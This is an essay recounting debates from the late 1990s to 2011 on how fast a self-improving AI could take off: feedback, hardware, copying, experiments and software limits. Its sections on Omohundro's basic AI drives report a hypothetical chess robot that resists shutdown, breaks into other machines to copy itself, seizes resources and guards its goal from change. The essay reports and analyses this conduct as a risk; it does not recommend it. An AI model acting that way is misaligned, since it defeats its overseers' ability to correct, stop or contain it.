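Self-improvement in this argument resembles a nuclear chain reaction. If every gain makes possible another gain 0.9 times as large, an endless series of them adds up to only ten times the first. If the factor is 1.1, the gains keep growing, and after 25 rounds they are more than ten times as large as the first. Yudkowsky was right that the two cases end very differently, but a factor above 1 doesn't guarantee a hard takeoff, because the speed also depends on how long each round takes. Those 25 rounds could take 25 years at a year each, or 25 minutes at a minute each.

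He had other reasons to expect a fast takeoff. In his comments on Vinge, he described a first stage, perhaps lasting a generation, in which people and technology improve each other. A second stage would begin once someone had written a seed AI, and it could be over in a fraction of a second. On 12 September Yudkowsky explained the difference in speed. Enhancing people takes two steps, because technology must first improve minds and those minds must then improve the technology, while an AI that rewrites itself needs only one. The surgical methods he had in mind for enhancing people would also take years and have to start in infancy.

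Hanson drew the opposite lesson from history. A smarter creature is better at making any given improvement, but people make the easiest improvements first, so the remaining ones are harder. Big, easy wins are rare, and most growth comes from many small steps. It also comes from the whole economy, with no single creature improving itself in isolation. (Ten years later this last point became the centre of his longer debate with Yudkowsky.)

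Yudkowsky read the same history differently. In biology he saw long periods of stability broken by sudden leaps, such as the rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe. In AI research he saw a few big wins among many failures. If progress was this uneven without feedback, he saw no reason why feedback would make it smooth. Neither of them had a way to count big wins, so each could see a different pattern in the same record.

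### Rising IQ scores and harder design tasks

Hanson's best evidence was in his comments on Vinge. Average IQ scores had risen dramatically during the twentieth century as people learned better ways to think and teach, but this rise, known as the Flynn effect, had been steady. Computers had also made engineers far more capable, in effect "smarter", yet the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, known as Moore's law, had not sped up. The engineers' design tasks had become harder at the same time.

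He found the same pattern in schools and factories. Students learn how to learn, but teachers cover the most valuable ideas first, so the benefit of another year of school eventually falls. Factory workers improve quickly and then more slowly. He added that a faster mind makes some kinds of production cheaper once, which gives world output a one-time increase but doesn't necessarily make it grow faster every year afterward.

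Later in 1998 Hanson quoted Yudkowsky's answer that none of these cases contains any feedback. The Flynn effect improves brains, but it doesn't improve evolution, the process that designed them. Better chips don't improve the brains of the people who design them. In each case an improver of roughly constant ability works on something other than itself, so it runs out of easy gains. An AI that improved its own intelligence would be able to find possible improvements after each gain that it couldn't find before.

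Hanson was not persuaded. Yudkowsky did not count past improvements in knowledge, communication, IQ or design tools as feedback. His argument therefore required some other ingredient of intelligence that had never changed but would matter enormously once it did, and Hanson doubted that it existed.

Hanson's examples show that greater ability doesn't guarantee faster progress. This is an objection to Vinge, who had mostly assumed that it would. Yudkowsky pointed out that the examples don't cover a system that does all of its own research. Sullivan's example of chips comes closest, since computers helped to design computers, but people still did the parts that the machines couldn't.

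Steady growth is also weaker evidence than either of them supposed. Suppose chips doubled in performance every two years while the research effort behind them doubled every ten. Performance would then double five times for each doubling of effort, so r, the returns to research in the growth equation, would be 5. If machines took over all of the research, progress would accelerate sharply, even though it had been steady before. If the effort had been doubling every year instead, r would be only 0.5, and progress would slow under full automation. Chip performance grows at the same rate in both cases, so an observer would also need the figures Hanson had asked the list for to tell them apart.

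### Leitl's case for hardware

Yudkowsky thought in 1998 that the world already had enough computers. Eugene Leitl, another regular on the list, thought this was wildly optimistic. Leitl (2000), in *Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, named two bottlenecks: fast hardware with enough memory, and a way to program it to act intelligently. He didn't think people could solve them separately, because the design of the hardware determines which kinds of program run well on it.

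Leitl proposed to work in two stages. Researchers would first use existing computers to search for a general method, with the brain and simulations of evolving artificial life as guides. They would then start a process of self-enhancement, in which the system looked for the best combination of hardware and software. Leitl thought the system could handle this stage itself. He warned that the process might contain positive feedback loops and that people should approach it "very, very carefully".

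Leitl also sketched a machine for the first stage, with about a thousand cheap signal processors wired together in a cube and roughly a gigabyte of fast memory in total. It would simulate a billion simple cells, updating each about a hundred times a second. Leitl wrote that Yudkowsky was "below my radar screen" until he had hardware of this class and far beyond.

In September 2001 another member, Charles Hixson, suggested that a cluster of 125 ordinary processors might be enough for an AI once the software was ready. Leitl replied that running AI on current hardware was like running it on a paper-tape computer worked by trained termites. He argued that Moore's law described how many components fit on a chip, that real performance was falling behind it, and that processors spent too much time waiting for data from memory. AI, he said, would need a very large number of cheap processors with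 fast connections between them. He also rejected the hope that the brain wastes most of its capacity, because earlier estimates of what AI would need had so often been too low.

Leitl was broadly right about the kind of machine. Today's large AI systems run on thousands of specialised parallel chips, although their developers train them by methods quite unlike his evolving cells. His argument was mainly about when a takeoff could begin, since he too expected feedback once the hardware existed. But it also affects the speed, because a first human-level AI that needs the largest computer in the world can't make a thousand copies of itself the next day, while one that runs on a small cluster, as Hixson imagined, can spread at once to hardware that people have already built.

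### Can a program search for a better program?

The most technical exchange of these years began in January 2001, when list members were discussing a film about Colossus, an American defence computer that becomes more capable soon after its makers switch it on. In *Singularity optimization*, Sandberg (2001) used the film to explain why he doubted that an AI could improve itself quickly just by thinking in isolation.

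His first argument concerned algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce a given result. A program can't increase its complexity just by writing more code, because the original program is already a complete recipe for everything it will write. To do that, it has to learn from something outside itself, or at least run experiments. But a program could become much more capable without becoming more complex in this sense. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, but working out good play from them takes enormous computation.

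Sandberg then described self-improvement as a search:

P_new = argmax_i V(P(i))

The current program P generates a numbered series of candidates, P(1), P(2) and so on. V is the estimated value of each candidate. The candidate with the highest V becomes the next program, which repeats the process.

The candidate programs can be pictured as a landscape in which better programs stand higher. A searcher can reach the top of a smooth hill by always stepping upwards, but this doesn't work on random ground, where the height of one spot is unrelated to the height of the next. Sandberg noted that most mathematically possible landscapes are random, and that no search method does better than any other when averaged over all of them. He expected the landscape of AI programs to be easier to search than this. But as a program becomes more complex, the number of possible successors to search through grows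 exponentially. Early gains might come quickly, but he guessed that intelligence would then grow like the logarithm of time, or more slowly.

For example, suppose the first improvement takes a day and each later one takes twice as long as the one before. Ten improvements would then take almost three years, and twenty would take about 2,900 years.

Yudkowsky replied the same day. He argued that a completely random landscape would make evolution and intelligence impossible, so it can't resemble the world we live in. He also complained that Sandberg had left out the recursion, since a better program should be better at searching. In the example above, if each improvement also doubled the speed of the search, every improvement would take one day. If each one more than doubled the speed, improvements would come faster and faster. So the key question was whether the searcher improves faster than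 the search gets harder, which is the same comparison as in the growth equation.

In his second post, Sandberg conceded that the real world is regular enough for intelligence to be useful, and said that his sequence of programs was meant to be recursive. But he thought the space of possible programs was much more chaotic than the world. An AI could avoid that chaos by learning from the world, but it would then have to wait for the world to respond.

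Yudkowsky also cited evolution as evidence. If improvement were logarithmic, he argued, most of evolution should have happened in its first million years. Since blind evolution had instead kept a steady or increasing pace, self-improvement should be exponential or better. An improver of constant ability adds the same amount each year, while one whose ability grows with its own improvements adds more each year. The argument works only if each gain is no harder to find than the last, and it requires some measure of evolutionary progress.

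Sandberg suggested extinction rates as a rough measure of evolutionary improvement, because fitter species should die out less often. The rates had fallen more and more slowly over the last half-billion years, as expected if improvement was levelling off. He also suspected that early evolution had been very fast but left no fossils. Yudkowsky thought extinction was a poor measure. He agreed that artificial life simulations and EURISKO levelled off, but said that technology and human knowledge did not. He argued that in any case it would be enough to make improvements people already understood, such as adding neurons to an uploaded human or moving a seed AI to vastly faster hardware.

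On 28 January Sandberg disputed this too. Growing software complexity might absorb even a millionfold gain in speed, and whales have huge brains but aren't geniuses. An uploaded dog would still be a dog after a billion years of thinking. He suggested that human knowledge grows exponentially because it is the sum of many small curves that each level off. Occasionally a breakthrough such as writing opens a new area and starts new curves. Finding these breakthroughs takes a lot of resources and many people trying different things.

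Sandberg's view was close to Yudkowsky's idea of snaps and bottlenecks. Both men expected bursts of progress separated by plateaus, but they disagreed about whether one AI could find the next breakthrough alone. Sandberg admitted that nobody could yet say how much better deliberate design would be than evolution at building brains. The exchange did not settle the shape of the landscape, and that uncertainty undermined confident forecasts on either side.

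### Takeoff "fans" and More's surge

By 2002 people on the list were using "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" as everyday terms. On 24 April Yudkowsky answered a member called spike66, who recalled that a group of them had discussed both at Extro-5, one of the Extropian conferences. In the hardest version spike66 knew, an AI writes all the remaining software in the last few minutes before the singularity, then moves every conscious being into a simulation so smoothly that nobody notices. Spike66 asked the "hard takeoff fans" whether he had this right.

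Yudkowsky said that any real superintelligence could move people into a simulation, but doing so without their consent would violate Friendliness. When Spike66 also wondered whether the simulated people would be puzzled that their own AI research never led to a singularity, Yudkowsky replied, "Suure AI has stagnated for fifty years."

More had returned to his idea of a surge two months earlier, in an exchange with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, More and Kurzweil (2002) compared three meanings of "Singularity": a horizon beyond which nobody can predict anything, a runaway AI that leaves people behind, and a surge, in which progress accelerates rapidly but without a break. More expected the surge. He granted that a single AI might still run away, but thought superintelligence more likely to emerge from large networks of people and computers, or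 from closer links between the two.

His reasons were largely economic. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved in the mid-1990s, because they first had to reorganise their work. Forecasters rarely allowed for such delays. More also worried that a sudden singularity appealed to people for the same reasons as the Christian rapture, and that some would stop looking after their health while they waited for it. He expected the change no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, with a best guess around the middle of the century.

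Kurzweil agreed that there would be at least a surge in progress, but expected it in the first half of the century. In his basic model, computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. This produces exponential growth with a constant doubling time, as in a closed loop with r exactly equal to 1. He believed the real trend was faster. By his figures, the time that computing power for a given cost took to double had fallen from three years in the early 1900s to two years around mid-century and one year by 2002.

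Kurzweil also wrote that exponential growth turns explosive after the "knee of the curve", but an exponential curve has no such point. It rises by the same percentage in every equal period, and the apparent bend moves when the graph's scale changes. He came close to saying this when he remarked that growth that never becomes infinite may look infinite to someone who can't keep up.

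## What was disputed in the "Hard Takeoff" thread of November 2010?

In mid-November 2010 Michael Anissimov, who worked for the Singularity Institute, posted a message titled "Hard Takeoff" to the extropy-chat list. He listed advantages an AGI would have over a person and argued that these made a rapid takeoff plausible. About two weeks earlier, Ben Goertzel had criticised the institute's fears about AGI in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)* (2010).

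Samantha Atkins, a programmer with thirty years' experience, answered Anissimov point by point. He replied on 15 November, and she wrote again a few hours later. Her second message, *Hard Takeoff* (Atkins, 2010), quotes his reply at length but includes only fragments of his opening list and her first answer.

For the full argument, Anissimov linked to the part on seed AI in Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). The paper listed ten advantages that other minds could have over human ones, including several of Anissimov's points. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a row of dominoes. The first improvement might make a few others possible or bring down the whole row, and we can't tell which from its size. He admitted that nobody knew when an AI would become able to keep improving without its programmers, or how fast progress would be after that. The paper therefore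 gave reasons to expect AI to pass human level, but not to expect this within days.

In his 2008 post *Hard takeoff*, Yudkowsky returned to his 1998 argument that a slow, steady climb was unlikely. A reader objected that someone who can't predict the course of a takeoff in numbers can't rule out a slow one either.

### Working without sleep

Anissimov thought an AGI could probably work around the clock. Atkins answered that this depended on how it stored long-term memories. Sleep seems to help people keep what they have learned, so an AGI with a brain-like memory might need breaks too. Anissimov replied that he meant an AGI, "not a simulation" of a brain, and that if an early AGI did need rest, removing the need would be a priority.

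In much of the exchange, Atkins objected that an advantage depended on the AGI's architecture, and Anissimov answered that he was assuming AGI. But "AGI" describes what a system can do, not how it works. Atkins pointed out that one way to build AGI is to emulate at least some parts of the brain, which might bring in many human limits. Anissimov's list therefore applies to AGIs that resemble ordinary software, and he needed to assume that people would build that kind first.

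A week has 168 hours, so an AGI that never stopped would do 4.2 times as much work as an equally able person who works 40 hours a week. In the growth equation, this advantage raises the starting speed once and leaves r, the returns to research, unchanged.

Even so, round-the-clock work could turn a soft takeoff into a hard one. In the earlier example with r at 2, it would cut the total time for ten doublings from about 40 months to nine or ten, which counts as hard by LessWrong's definition. This assumes that the AGI never has to wait for an experiment or a delivery.

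### Extra power for one part of the mind

Item 4 on Anissimov's list was to "overclock helpful modules on-the-fly". He meant giving more computing power to whichever part of the mind needed it, as programmers could already do with parts of a chess program. He compared this to a person who could briefly use the hearing part of the brain for sight to judge the path of an approaching projectile.

Atkins doubted that the analogy held, but left the question open with a "Perhaps". If a mind is highly integrated, isolating one activity in it may be as hard as in a human brain. However, an AGI might get much of the benefit without separate modules. Many current language models can spend more computing on a hard problem just by reasoning for longer before they answer.

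### Absorbing other computers

Anissimov wrote that a human brain stays at roughly 100 billion neurons and three pounds, while an AGI could add more hardware. Yudkowsky had compared the growth of brains with that of computing power. By his figures, the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, grew about sixfold in the five million years that led to modern humans, while computing power that doubles every 18 months grows sixfold in 3.9 years.

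Atkins thought other computers would be hard for an AGI to use. Programmers had written most of the software on them without expecting it to communicate with anything else, and an AGI might almost have to get inside their heads to use it well. It would also need permission to run on those machines, or have to take them over. She added that AGIs might not run on general-purpose computers at all.

Anissimov answered that the AGI's code only had to be able to run in parallel. Atkins seems to have been mostly describing an AGI that works with the programs already on a machine, whereas Anissimov's AGI could ignore those programs and run its own code. Running its own code is easier, provided the machine is suitable and nobody stops the AGI.

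Running in parallel has limits too. Suppose an AGI can divide 95 percent of a task among many machines but has to do the other 5 percent in sequence. A thousand machines would finish the task only about 20 times as fast as one, and a million would be hardly any faster.

Atkins said she "mostly" conceded the point about hardware. She agreed that an AGI could deal with a computer much more efficiently than a person can and make much better use of online information. Her concession was narrower than "mostly" suggests, because using information from other computers isn't the same as thinking with them.

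Yudkowsky had suggested a route that avoids most of her objections. An AI project that achieved an important result might attract enough money to buy or rent a cluster hundreds of times larger. The AI would have permission to use the cluster, and its owners could choose suitable machines. The speed would then depend on how much suitable hardware was on the market.

### Making copies

Atkins accepted that people could copy an AGI, but she doubted that its copies could share what they learned. A person's knowledge is spread across connections that differ from one brain to the next, so nobody can transfer a piece of it to someone else. An AGI that learned in a similar way would have the same problem. If one copy studied chemistry and another studied law, a laboratory could duplicate either one, but it couldn't combine them into a chemist who also knew law.

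Yudkowsky had expected advanced AIs to exchange thoughts, memories and skills directly. A later survey, *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences*, cites work by Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola on "mind coalescence", the merging of separate minds. If either were possible, Atkins's limit would disappear. But a takeoff may not need either, because a laboratory could train one excellent AI researcher and run ten thousand copies. The limit would start to matter when the copies made different discoveries and had to explain them to one another.

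The number of copies depends on money and hardware. Salamon (2011) argued that once researchers had designed the first AI, they could create more just by copying its software. Owners could keep buying computers to run more copies until another copy would earn less than its computing cost. If software had been the bottleneck, there might already be enough hardware to run AIs much faster than people think. Sandberg and Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute had discussed this case in an October 2010 talk, which Sandberg summarised in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).

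AI companies now routinely run many copies of the same model. It is less clear how much this speeds up research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) warns that the copies may still have to wait for people.

### A sense for code

Anissimov's most unusual claim was that an AGI could have a sense for code, much as animals have sight and smell. He wrote that lizards have brain circuits for judging whether another lizard is worth fighting or mating with, and that people have a visual cortex larger than a whole mouse brain. Nobody evolved to read code, so programmers have to reason it out. He asked Atkins to imagine people who had evolved for millions of years in conditions where bad programmers died childless.

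The idea came from Yudkowsky, who thought an AI with a sense for code might program better than people before it matched their general intelligence. He compared human programmers to blind painters putting down one pixel at a time.

A LessWrong post, *Sensory modality for code*, tries to work out what this would mean, starting with robot football. A vision system has to find the ball and the robots in the signals from a camera above the pitch. A sense for code would presumably do something similar with a program, so that the AI would notice a faulty loop as directly as a person notices a red ball.

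Atkins replied that AGIs don't evolve, so they would have such a sense only if someone designed it. An AGI made for chess might know nothing about programming. People think with neurons but have no sense for them, and an AGI could likewise be as intelligent as a person without being an expert on its own code.

Atkins was right that general intelligence doesn't imply this skill, and Yudkowsky would probably have agreed, since he expected programmers to build the sense in. She also said that if she were working towards AGI, she would first build assistants for programmers and tools that search and tidy up code automatically. If other developers had the same idea, the first AGI would probably be good at programming after all.

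AI development has gone roughly this way. In a 2026 paper on recursive self-improvement, Cunningham and colleagues could already estimate how much more productive AI research had become since the launch of coding agents. But Atkins's comparison with neurons has also held up well. A language model's abilities lie mostly in billions of numbers that it acquired in training, and being good at Python doesn't enable it to read them, just as people can't feel their own neurons. It can still help write the programs that train its successor.

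### Would an AGI want to improve itself?

Atkins's other main doubt was about motive. People can already improve themselves in many ways, she wrote, but very few take the trouble. An AGI that wasn't autonomous would do what its owners told it to, and they might have other priorities. According to *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?*, the engineer J. Storrs Hall had made a related argument in 2008, that an AI would have to earn its living and could probably spare only a small share of its resources for self-improvement.

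Anissimov answered with *The basic AI drives*, a paper that computer scientist Steve Omohundro had presented at the first conference on AGI in 2008. Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and expected them to appear "unless explicitly counteracted".

Omohundro's example was a chess-playing robot. He said it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. In his account, the robot would do these things without being programmed to, because they follow from having a goal and being good at finding ways to reach it.

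Suppose the robot's goal is to win as many games as possible. It plays 100 games a day, wins 60 percent of them and expects to run for 1,000 days, which would give it 60,000 wins. If it first stops for ten days to rewrite its software and then wins 70 percent, it will finish with 69,300, so it has a reason to improve itself even though nobody asked it to. If its owner plans to switch it off halfway through, it would lose half of its wins, so it also has a reason to prevent that. More computers would let it play more games at once.

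The same example shows when the drive would be absent. With fewer than 70 days left, the robot would lose more wins during the rewrite than it would gain afterwards. A robot that cared only about its next move would have no reason to rewrite itself or avoid the switch. Omohundro's argument therefore requires a goal that extends well into the future and depends on events in the world.

He didn't think a ban on self-improvement would work. In the transcript of his 2008 talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he suggested that an AI unable to alter its own code might build a second program to do the improved thinking for it. Even an AI designed to feel disgust at changing itself might treat the disgust as another obstacle.

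The talk cites the $8 billion a year that people spend on self-improvement as evidence that it is a natural force. In an American economy of more than $14 trillion, that was about one dollar in every 1,800, which seems to fit Atkins's view at least as well. The figure presumably leaves out schools and universities, where people spend far more. Another weakness of the comparison is that self-improvement usually takes people years of effort, while an AI might only need to test a new version of a program.

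The argument about drives may matter less for a hard takeoff than Anissimov and Atkins supposed. If an AI company tells its AGI to design a better one, a takeoff can start whether or not the AGI has drives of its own. Atkins's point about owners is strong for a machine bought to run a warehouse, but much weaker for one that belongs to a laboratory competing to build the best AI.

### Would it question its goal?

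Atkins had already argued with Omohundro in person, and she thought his example was self-defeating. A machine concerned only with chess would be very unlikely to explore all the subjects that might make it a stronger player, because it would have to be a generalist even to notice them. But a generalist would also come across subjects about how to weigh different values. If it understood them, it would tend not to remain "a single minded chess playing machine from hell".

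The first half of this reply works well for ordinary chess programs. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) makes a similar objection, that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the possibilities its designers gave it to search. The program compares board positions, and disabling the off switch isn't one of them. But Omohundro was writing about a robot that chooses among actions in the world, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

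The robot also wouldn't have to master many subjects before it became troublesome. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced the case for self-protection to the point that a chess player that has been turned off can't play chess. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew could explain this to friends. Breaking into other computers takes more knowledge, but not knowledge of moral philosophy. A machine could therefore be capable of harm while its knowledge was still too narrow for it to have the second thoughts Atkins expected.

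The second half of her reply raises a harder problem, which is that a machine might understand a value without adopting it. An atheist can know a religion's teachings thoroughly and remain unconvinced. Omohundro argued that a machine would judge any change to its goal by the goal it already had. A chess robot deciding whether to start caring about people would predict that it would then play less chess, so it would reject the change. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) applies this argument even to a change as mild as adding checkers to its goal.

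He did allow exceptions. An AI might delete part of its goal to save storage space, or give itself a desire for revenge to deter attacks. A very poor one might accept payment to promote an advertiser's products. In each case the AI gives up something to serve its original goal. His exceptions don't include an AI being persuaded by a good moral argument.

Atkins therefore needed the premise that understanding moral arguments changes what a machine wants. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether this is true even of people. Hume thought reason alone could never move anyone to act, and Kant thought it could. Atkins could point out that people, the only known general intelligences, sometimes give up a lifelong aim after thinking about it. But plenty of well-educated people have used their knowledge for terrible purposes.

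Omohundro's case depended on the machine already having a settled goal when it encountered these arguments. He supported this premise with an argument from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and pay for every trip. He argued that a machine able to inspect itself would want to remove such inconsistencies and would end up with a utility function, a single scale on which it ranks every outcome. It would then protect that scale from change.

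Atkins could still be partly right. Omohundro himself expected the first AIs to have vague goals, buried in their code, which they would need to clarify. An AI still working out what its makers had meant by "play good chess" could draw on everything it had read about what people value. Whether its interpretation was humane or fanatical might depend on how it learned. The argument about consistency doesn't settle that, since a fanatic can be perfectly consistent.

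Even if Atkins was right, her argument is more about danger than speed. A machine that gave up chess to cure diseases would still find greater intelligence useful, and might improve itself just as fast.

### Anissimov's complaint about other transhumanists

In his opening post, Anissimov complained that most transhumanists dismissed a hard takeoff without considering it or didn't know there was anything to discuss. He predicted that most replies would ignore his specific points and reject the idea for its "low intuitive plausibility". Atkins objected to claims about "most transhumanists", and said Anissimov was in effect calling people lazy or stupid before they had disagreed with him.

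He answered that he meant most of the more than 500 transhumanists he had talked to. That is a lot of conversations, but they don't amount to a survey, because people who talk to an advocate aren't a random sample and the advocate decides what counts as a dismissal. Omohundro also recalled hostility, with listeners at his lectures standing up, red in the face, and screaming at him.

Dismissing the idea on intuition alone wouldn't have shown that it was wrong, but Anissimov sometimes relied on intuition too. When he wrote that people are idiots compared with potential superintelligences, Atkins replied that one could equally imagine a being to whom people were of less use than amoebas are to us, and asked, "So what?" Anissimov's remark was about how far intelligence might rise, not how soon or how quickly.

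Anissimov said he wanted critics to deal with his central point instead of attacking him personally. He admitted that Atkins had addressed his arguments, and thanked her for it.

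## What could slow an intelligence explosion down?

In early 2011 Anders Sandberg returned from the Winter Intelligence workshop, struck by how confident some people were about the speed of self-improvement. Some expected it to be so fast that one winner would take everything, while others thought it would be slow enough for several superintelligences to emerge. He asked the extropy-chat list what would limit the speed most, and suggested seven possibilities: economic growth, investment, the gathering of empirical information, software complexity, hardware, bandwidth and lightspeed lags.

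Loosemore and Goertzel (2011), in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, quoted his post and tried to refute every item. They assumed an AGI that could understand its own design, because with a machine that could only run a household, research would still move at the pace of human thought. They counted the explosion as beginning when a well-qualified AGI starts work at an AGI laboratory, so they set aside the question of how anyone would build it.

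They wanted to show that such an AGI would probably rise from human level, which they called 1H, to between 100H and 1,000H. At 1,000H, machines would make discoveries a thousand times as fast as people do now, and an AGI could go from school physics to relativity in a day. (Einstein needed about nine years, which at that rate would be a little over three days, but the point stands.)

A thousandfold rise is about ten doublings. Loosemore and Goertzel thought the first doubling might take five years if the AGI needed a rare and expensive supercomputer, or two months if it ran on ordinary machines. If every doubling took as long as the first, the rise would take fifty years or twenty months. They were willing to call either an explosion, so the takeoff could be soft even if all their replies were right.

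### Economic growth and investment

Loosemore and Goertzel replied that a working AGI would attract money even in a stagnant economy such as Japan's. Software firms, financial traders and armies would have uses for it, and governments would race to build it first, with efforts on the scale of the Apollo programme. AGI research had little funding in 2011, but Loosemore and Goertzel expected an investment boom eventually, like the one behind the internet in the late 1990s.

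The boom came, but turning money into machines takes time. Apollo had enormous funding, yet the first Moon landing came eight years after President Kennedy announced the goal. An AGI's owners would also have to wait for chip factories and power stations. Economic growth can't slow a weekend-long takeoff, which uses only existing machines, but it could limit the speed of one that lasts ten years. The money available from investors may also be limited. An August 2026 issue of Epoch AI's weekly newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, was about whether a lack of finance would hold back AI computing, with the AI company Anthropic as its example.

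### Waiting for experiments

An AGI would have to learn about the world to improve itself, and some of that learning might be slow. Loosemore and Goertzel admitted that adding more workers doesn't speed up every process. An AGI trying to build faster chips, for example, might have to wait for silicon crystals to grow. But they thought a clever experimenter might find a tiny experiment that gave the same information sooner, or use nanotechnology to speed up the slow steps.

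Loosemore and Goertzel based their main reply on how research works today. Companies complain that good scientists are scarce and expensive, not that nature is too slow, so the supply of scientists must be limiting research now. They argued that it would be a strange coincidence if experiments had also reached their maximum speed. With twice as many scientists, some would surely find faster ways to experiment.

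Scientists and experiments can both be scarce at once, because laboratories pay for scientists and equipment from the same budget. A director with idle microscopes hires biologists, and one whose biologists queue for microscopes buys more microscopes, until extra money would help about as much spent on either. Doubling only the number of scientists then makes research much less than twice as fast. Complaints about salaries are weak evidence that scientists are the main constraint, since a company can bargain over salaries but not over how long a cell takes to divide.

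Loosemore and Goertzel were probably right that experiments could go faster than they do. But they treated the speed of experiments as a limit that research either has or hasn't reached, and slow steps can delay research long before it reaches that limit. If an AGI did the thinking in a 1,000-day project a thousand times as fast but couldn't speed up the rest, the project would still take at least as long as the other steps.

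| Share of time the AGI can't speed up | New length of the project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100.9 days | 9.9 times |
| 1% | 11 days | 91 times |
| 0.1% | 2 days | 500 times |
| None | 1 day | 1,000 times |

In the first case, even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only ten times as fast. Research could reach 100H only if the steps that an AGI can't speed up take at most 0.9 percent of its present time. The coincidence argument may be good enough for a tenfold speed-up, but it gives little support for a thousandfold one.

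Real research is more flexible than this example. A laboratory with enough equipment can run a hundred experiments at once, so it can get more results a year even if no single result comes sooner. Researchers can also skip some experiments by thinking harder about the rest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* allows for this with a formula in which research effort is C^0.7 × P^0.3, where C is the amount of thinking, P is physical labour and equipment, and 0.7 is labour's share of research spending in American data. If C rises a thousandfold and P stays the same, effort rises about 126-fold. The true figure may be lower, because labour's share includes pay for physical work.

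How long an AI has to wait also depends on what it is trying to learn. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a sceptical post on LessWrong, asked why no program had taught itself chess from the rules alone. A later commenter pointed out that AlphaZero, from the AI laboratory DeepMind, had since done so. It learned in 2017 by playing against itself, and a computer can play millions of such games without waiting for the outside world. The post's example of seduction has held up better, because a copy of a human mind that wanted to learn it would still have to wait for people to respond.

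In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala finds the same pattern among human experts. Weather forecasters become very good because they quickly learn whether they were right, while intelligence analysts may never find out. Even so, Sotala knows of no firm minimum time for an AI to become superhuman, and considers days or weeks plausible.

### Can faster hardware replace better software?

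An AGI might understand its software and still find it too complicated to improve. Loosemore and Goertzel thought this unlikely, partly because an AGI could connect itself directly to programming tools. But their main answer was that the AGI could leave its software alone and develop faster hardware, since running the same program a thousand times as fast would itself amount to an intelligence explosion.

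A commenter in *[link] Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, a LessWrong discussion of the article, called clock speed "the killer argument" but objected that the AGI would have to invent the faster hardware with the intelligence it already had. People already design faster chips this way, and nobody calls that an explosion. Nanotechnology and clever micro-experiments wouldn't help with the first step, because the AGI would have to invent those too.

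This objection is right about the start, when a single human-level AGI would add one more engineer to a very large industry. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* adds that the AGI couldn't make chips without the rest of the economy. The AGI would have to buy them or persuade people to build factories, and it would have to do this without the extra intelligence the new chips might provide.

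After the first round, though, the AGI itself thinks faster, an advantage human engineers don't get from a new chip. The next round will be shorter if thinking takes up much of the time. Suppose designing a new generation of chips takes two years and building the factory takes three. An AGI that thinks a thousand times as fast could finish the design in less than a day, but each generation would still take about three years.

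Loosemore and Goertzel also wrote that a large increase in hardware speed was already on the way without help from AGI. But the clock speeds of ordinary processors had almost stopped rising by then, and have risen little since. Language models still write much faster than people because their chips do thousands of calculations at once. So an AI can outpace people without a faster clock, but the next thousandfold gain in speed may not arrive by itself.

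The LessWrong post that opened the discussion complained that the article spent too little time on software complexity. Chip design involves versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through many cities, and memory design involves a similarly hard problem called graph colouring. McDermott had used such problems in his objection to Chalmers. If the time to find a perfect solution doubles with every extra component, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only ten more components in the same time.

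Commenters on the sceptical post answered that real design problems may be regular enough to be much easier than the worst cases, and that hardware had so far improved quickly despite such problems. Engineers also don't need the best possible layout, only one better than last year's. These problems are therefore a reason to expect diminishing returns, but not to expect progress to stop.

### Why an early singularity might be softer

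Loosemore and Goertzel made their biggest concession on hardware. They considered the ability to copy an experienced AGI central to an intelligence explosion. If the first AGI needed one of the world's best supercomputers, people might manage to build hundreds of such machines within a couple of years, but not a million. The explosion would then start slowly and speed up as hardware got cheaper. If the first AGI needed only modest hardware, the explosion would start at full speed.

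They didn't see hardware as a serious objection because they thought an explosion would follow in either case. But their answer doesn't settle whether the takeoff would be hard or soft. Leitl had long argued that AGI would need enormous machines, which would mean a slow start.

In October 2010 Sandberg and Carl Shulman had given a reason to expect one case or the other, depending on when AGI arrives. Sandberg explains in *Why early singularities are softer* that they doubted a common argument that cheap computers as powerful as a brain would lead to human-level AI within thirty years. They were doubtful because hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence.

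Perhaps progress in AI depended on rare insights that had to come one after another. Sandberg thought 10,000 people working for a year probably couldn't beat 1,000 people working for ten, because researchers have to see the results of one experiment before they can plan the next.

If the software turns out to be easy, someone will build AGI as soon as a project can afford the hardware. Few computers will be available for extra copies, so at first the explosion can grow only as fast as the supply of hardware. If the software is hard, computers will keep improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. By the time they succeed, there will be much more hardware than one AGI needs, which Sandberg called a "hardware overhang". The AGI could immediately run faster or in many copies.

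For example, suppose that computing power for a given price doubles every two years, and that in 2030 the largest project can afford to run one human-level AGI. If researchers have the software by then, they can run one AGI in 2030 and two in 2032. If they don't have the software until 2050, the same budget pays for about a thousand AGIs from the first day. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a singularity that comes late but smoothly.

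He worried more about a late, sudden intelligence explosion and looked for ways to avoid it. One was to slow Moore's law, though he doubted anyone would want to. Another was to speed up whole brain emulation, but if neuroscience proved to be the slow part, there would already be more computing power than emulations needed by the time they arrived.

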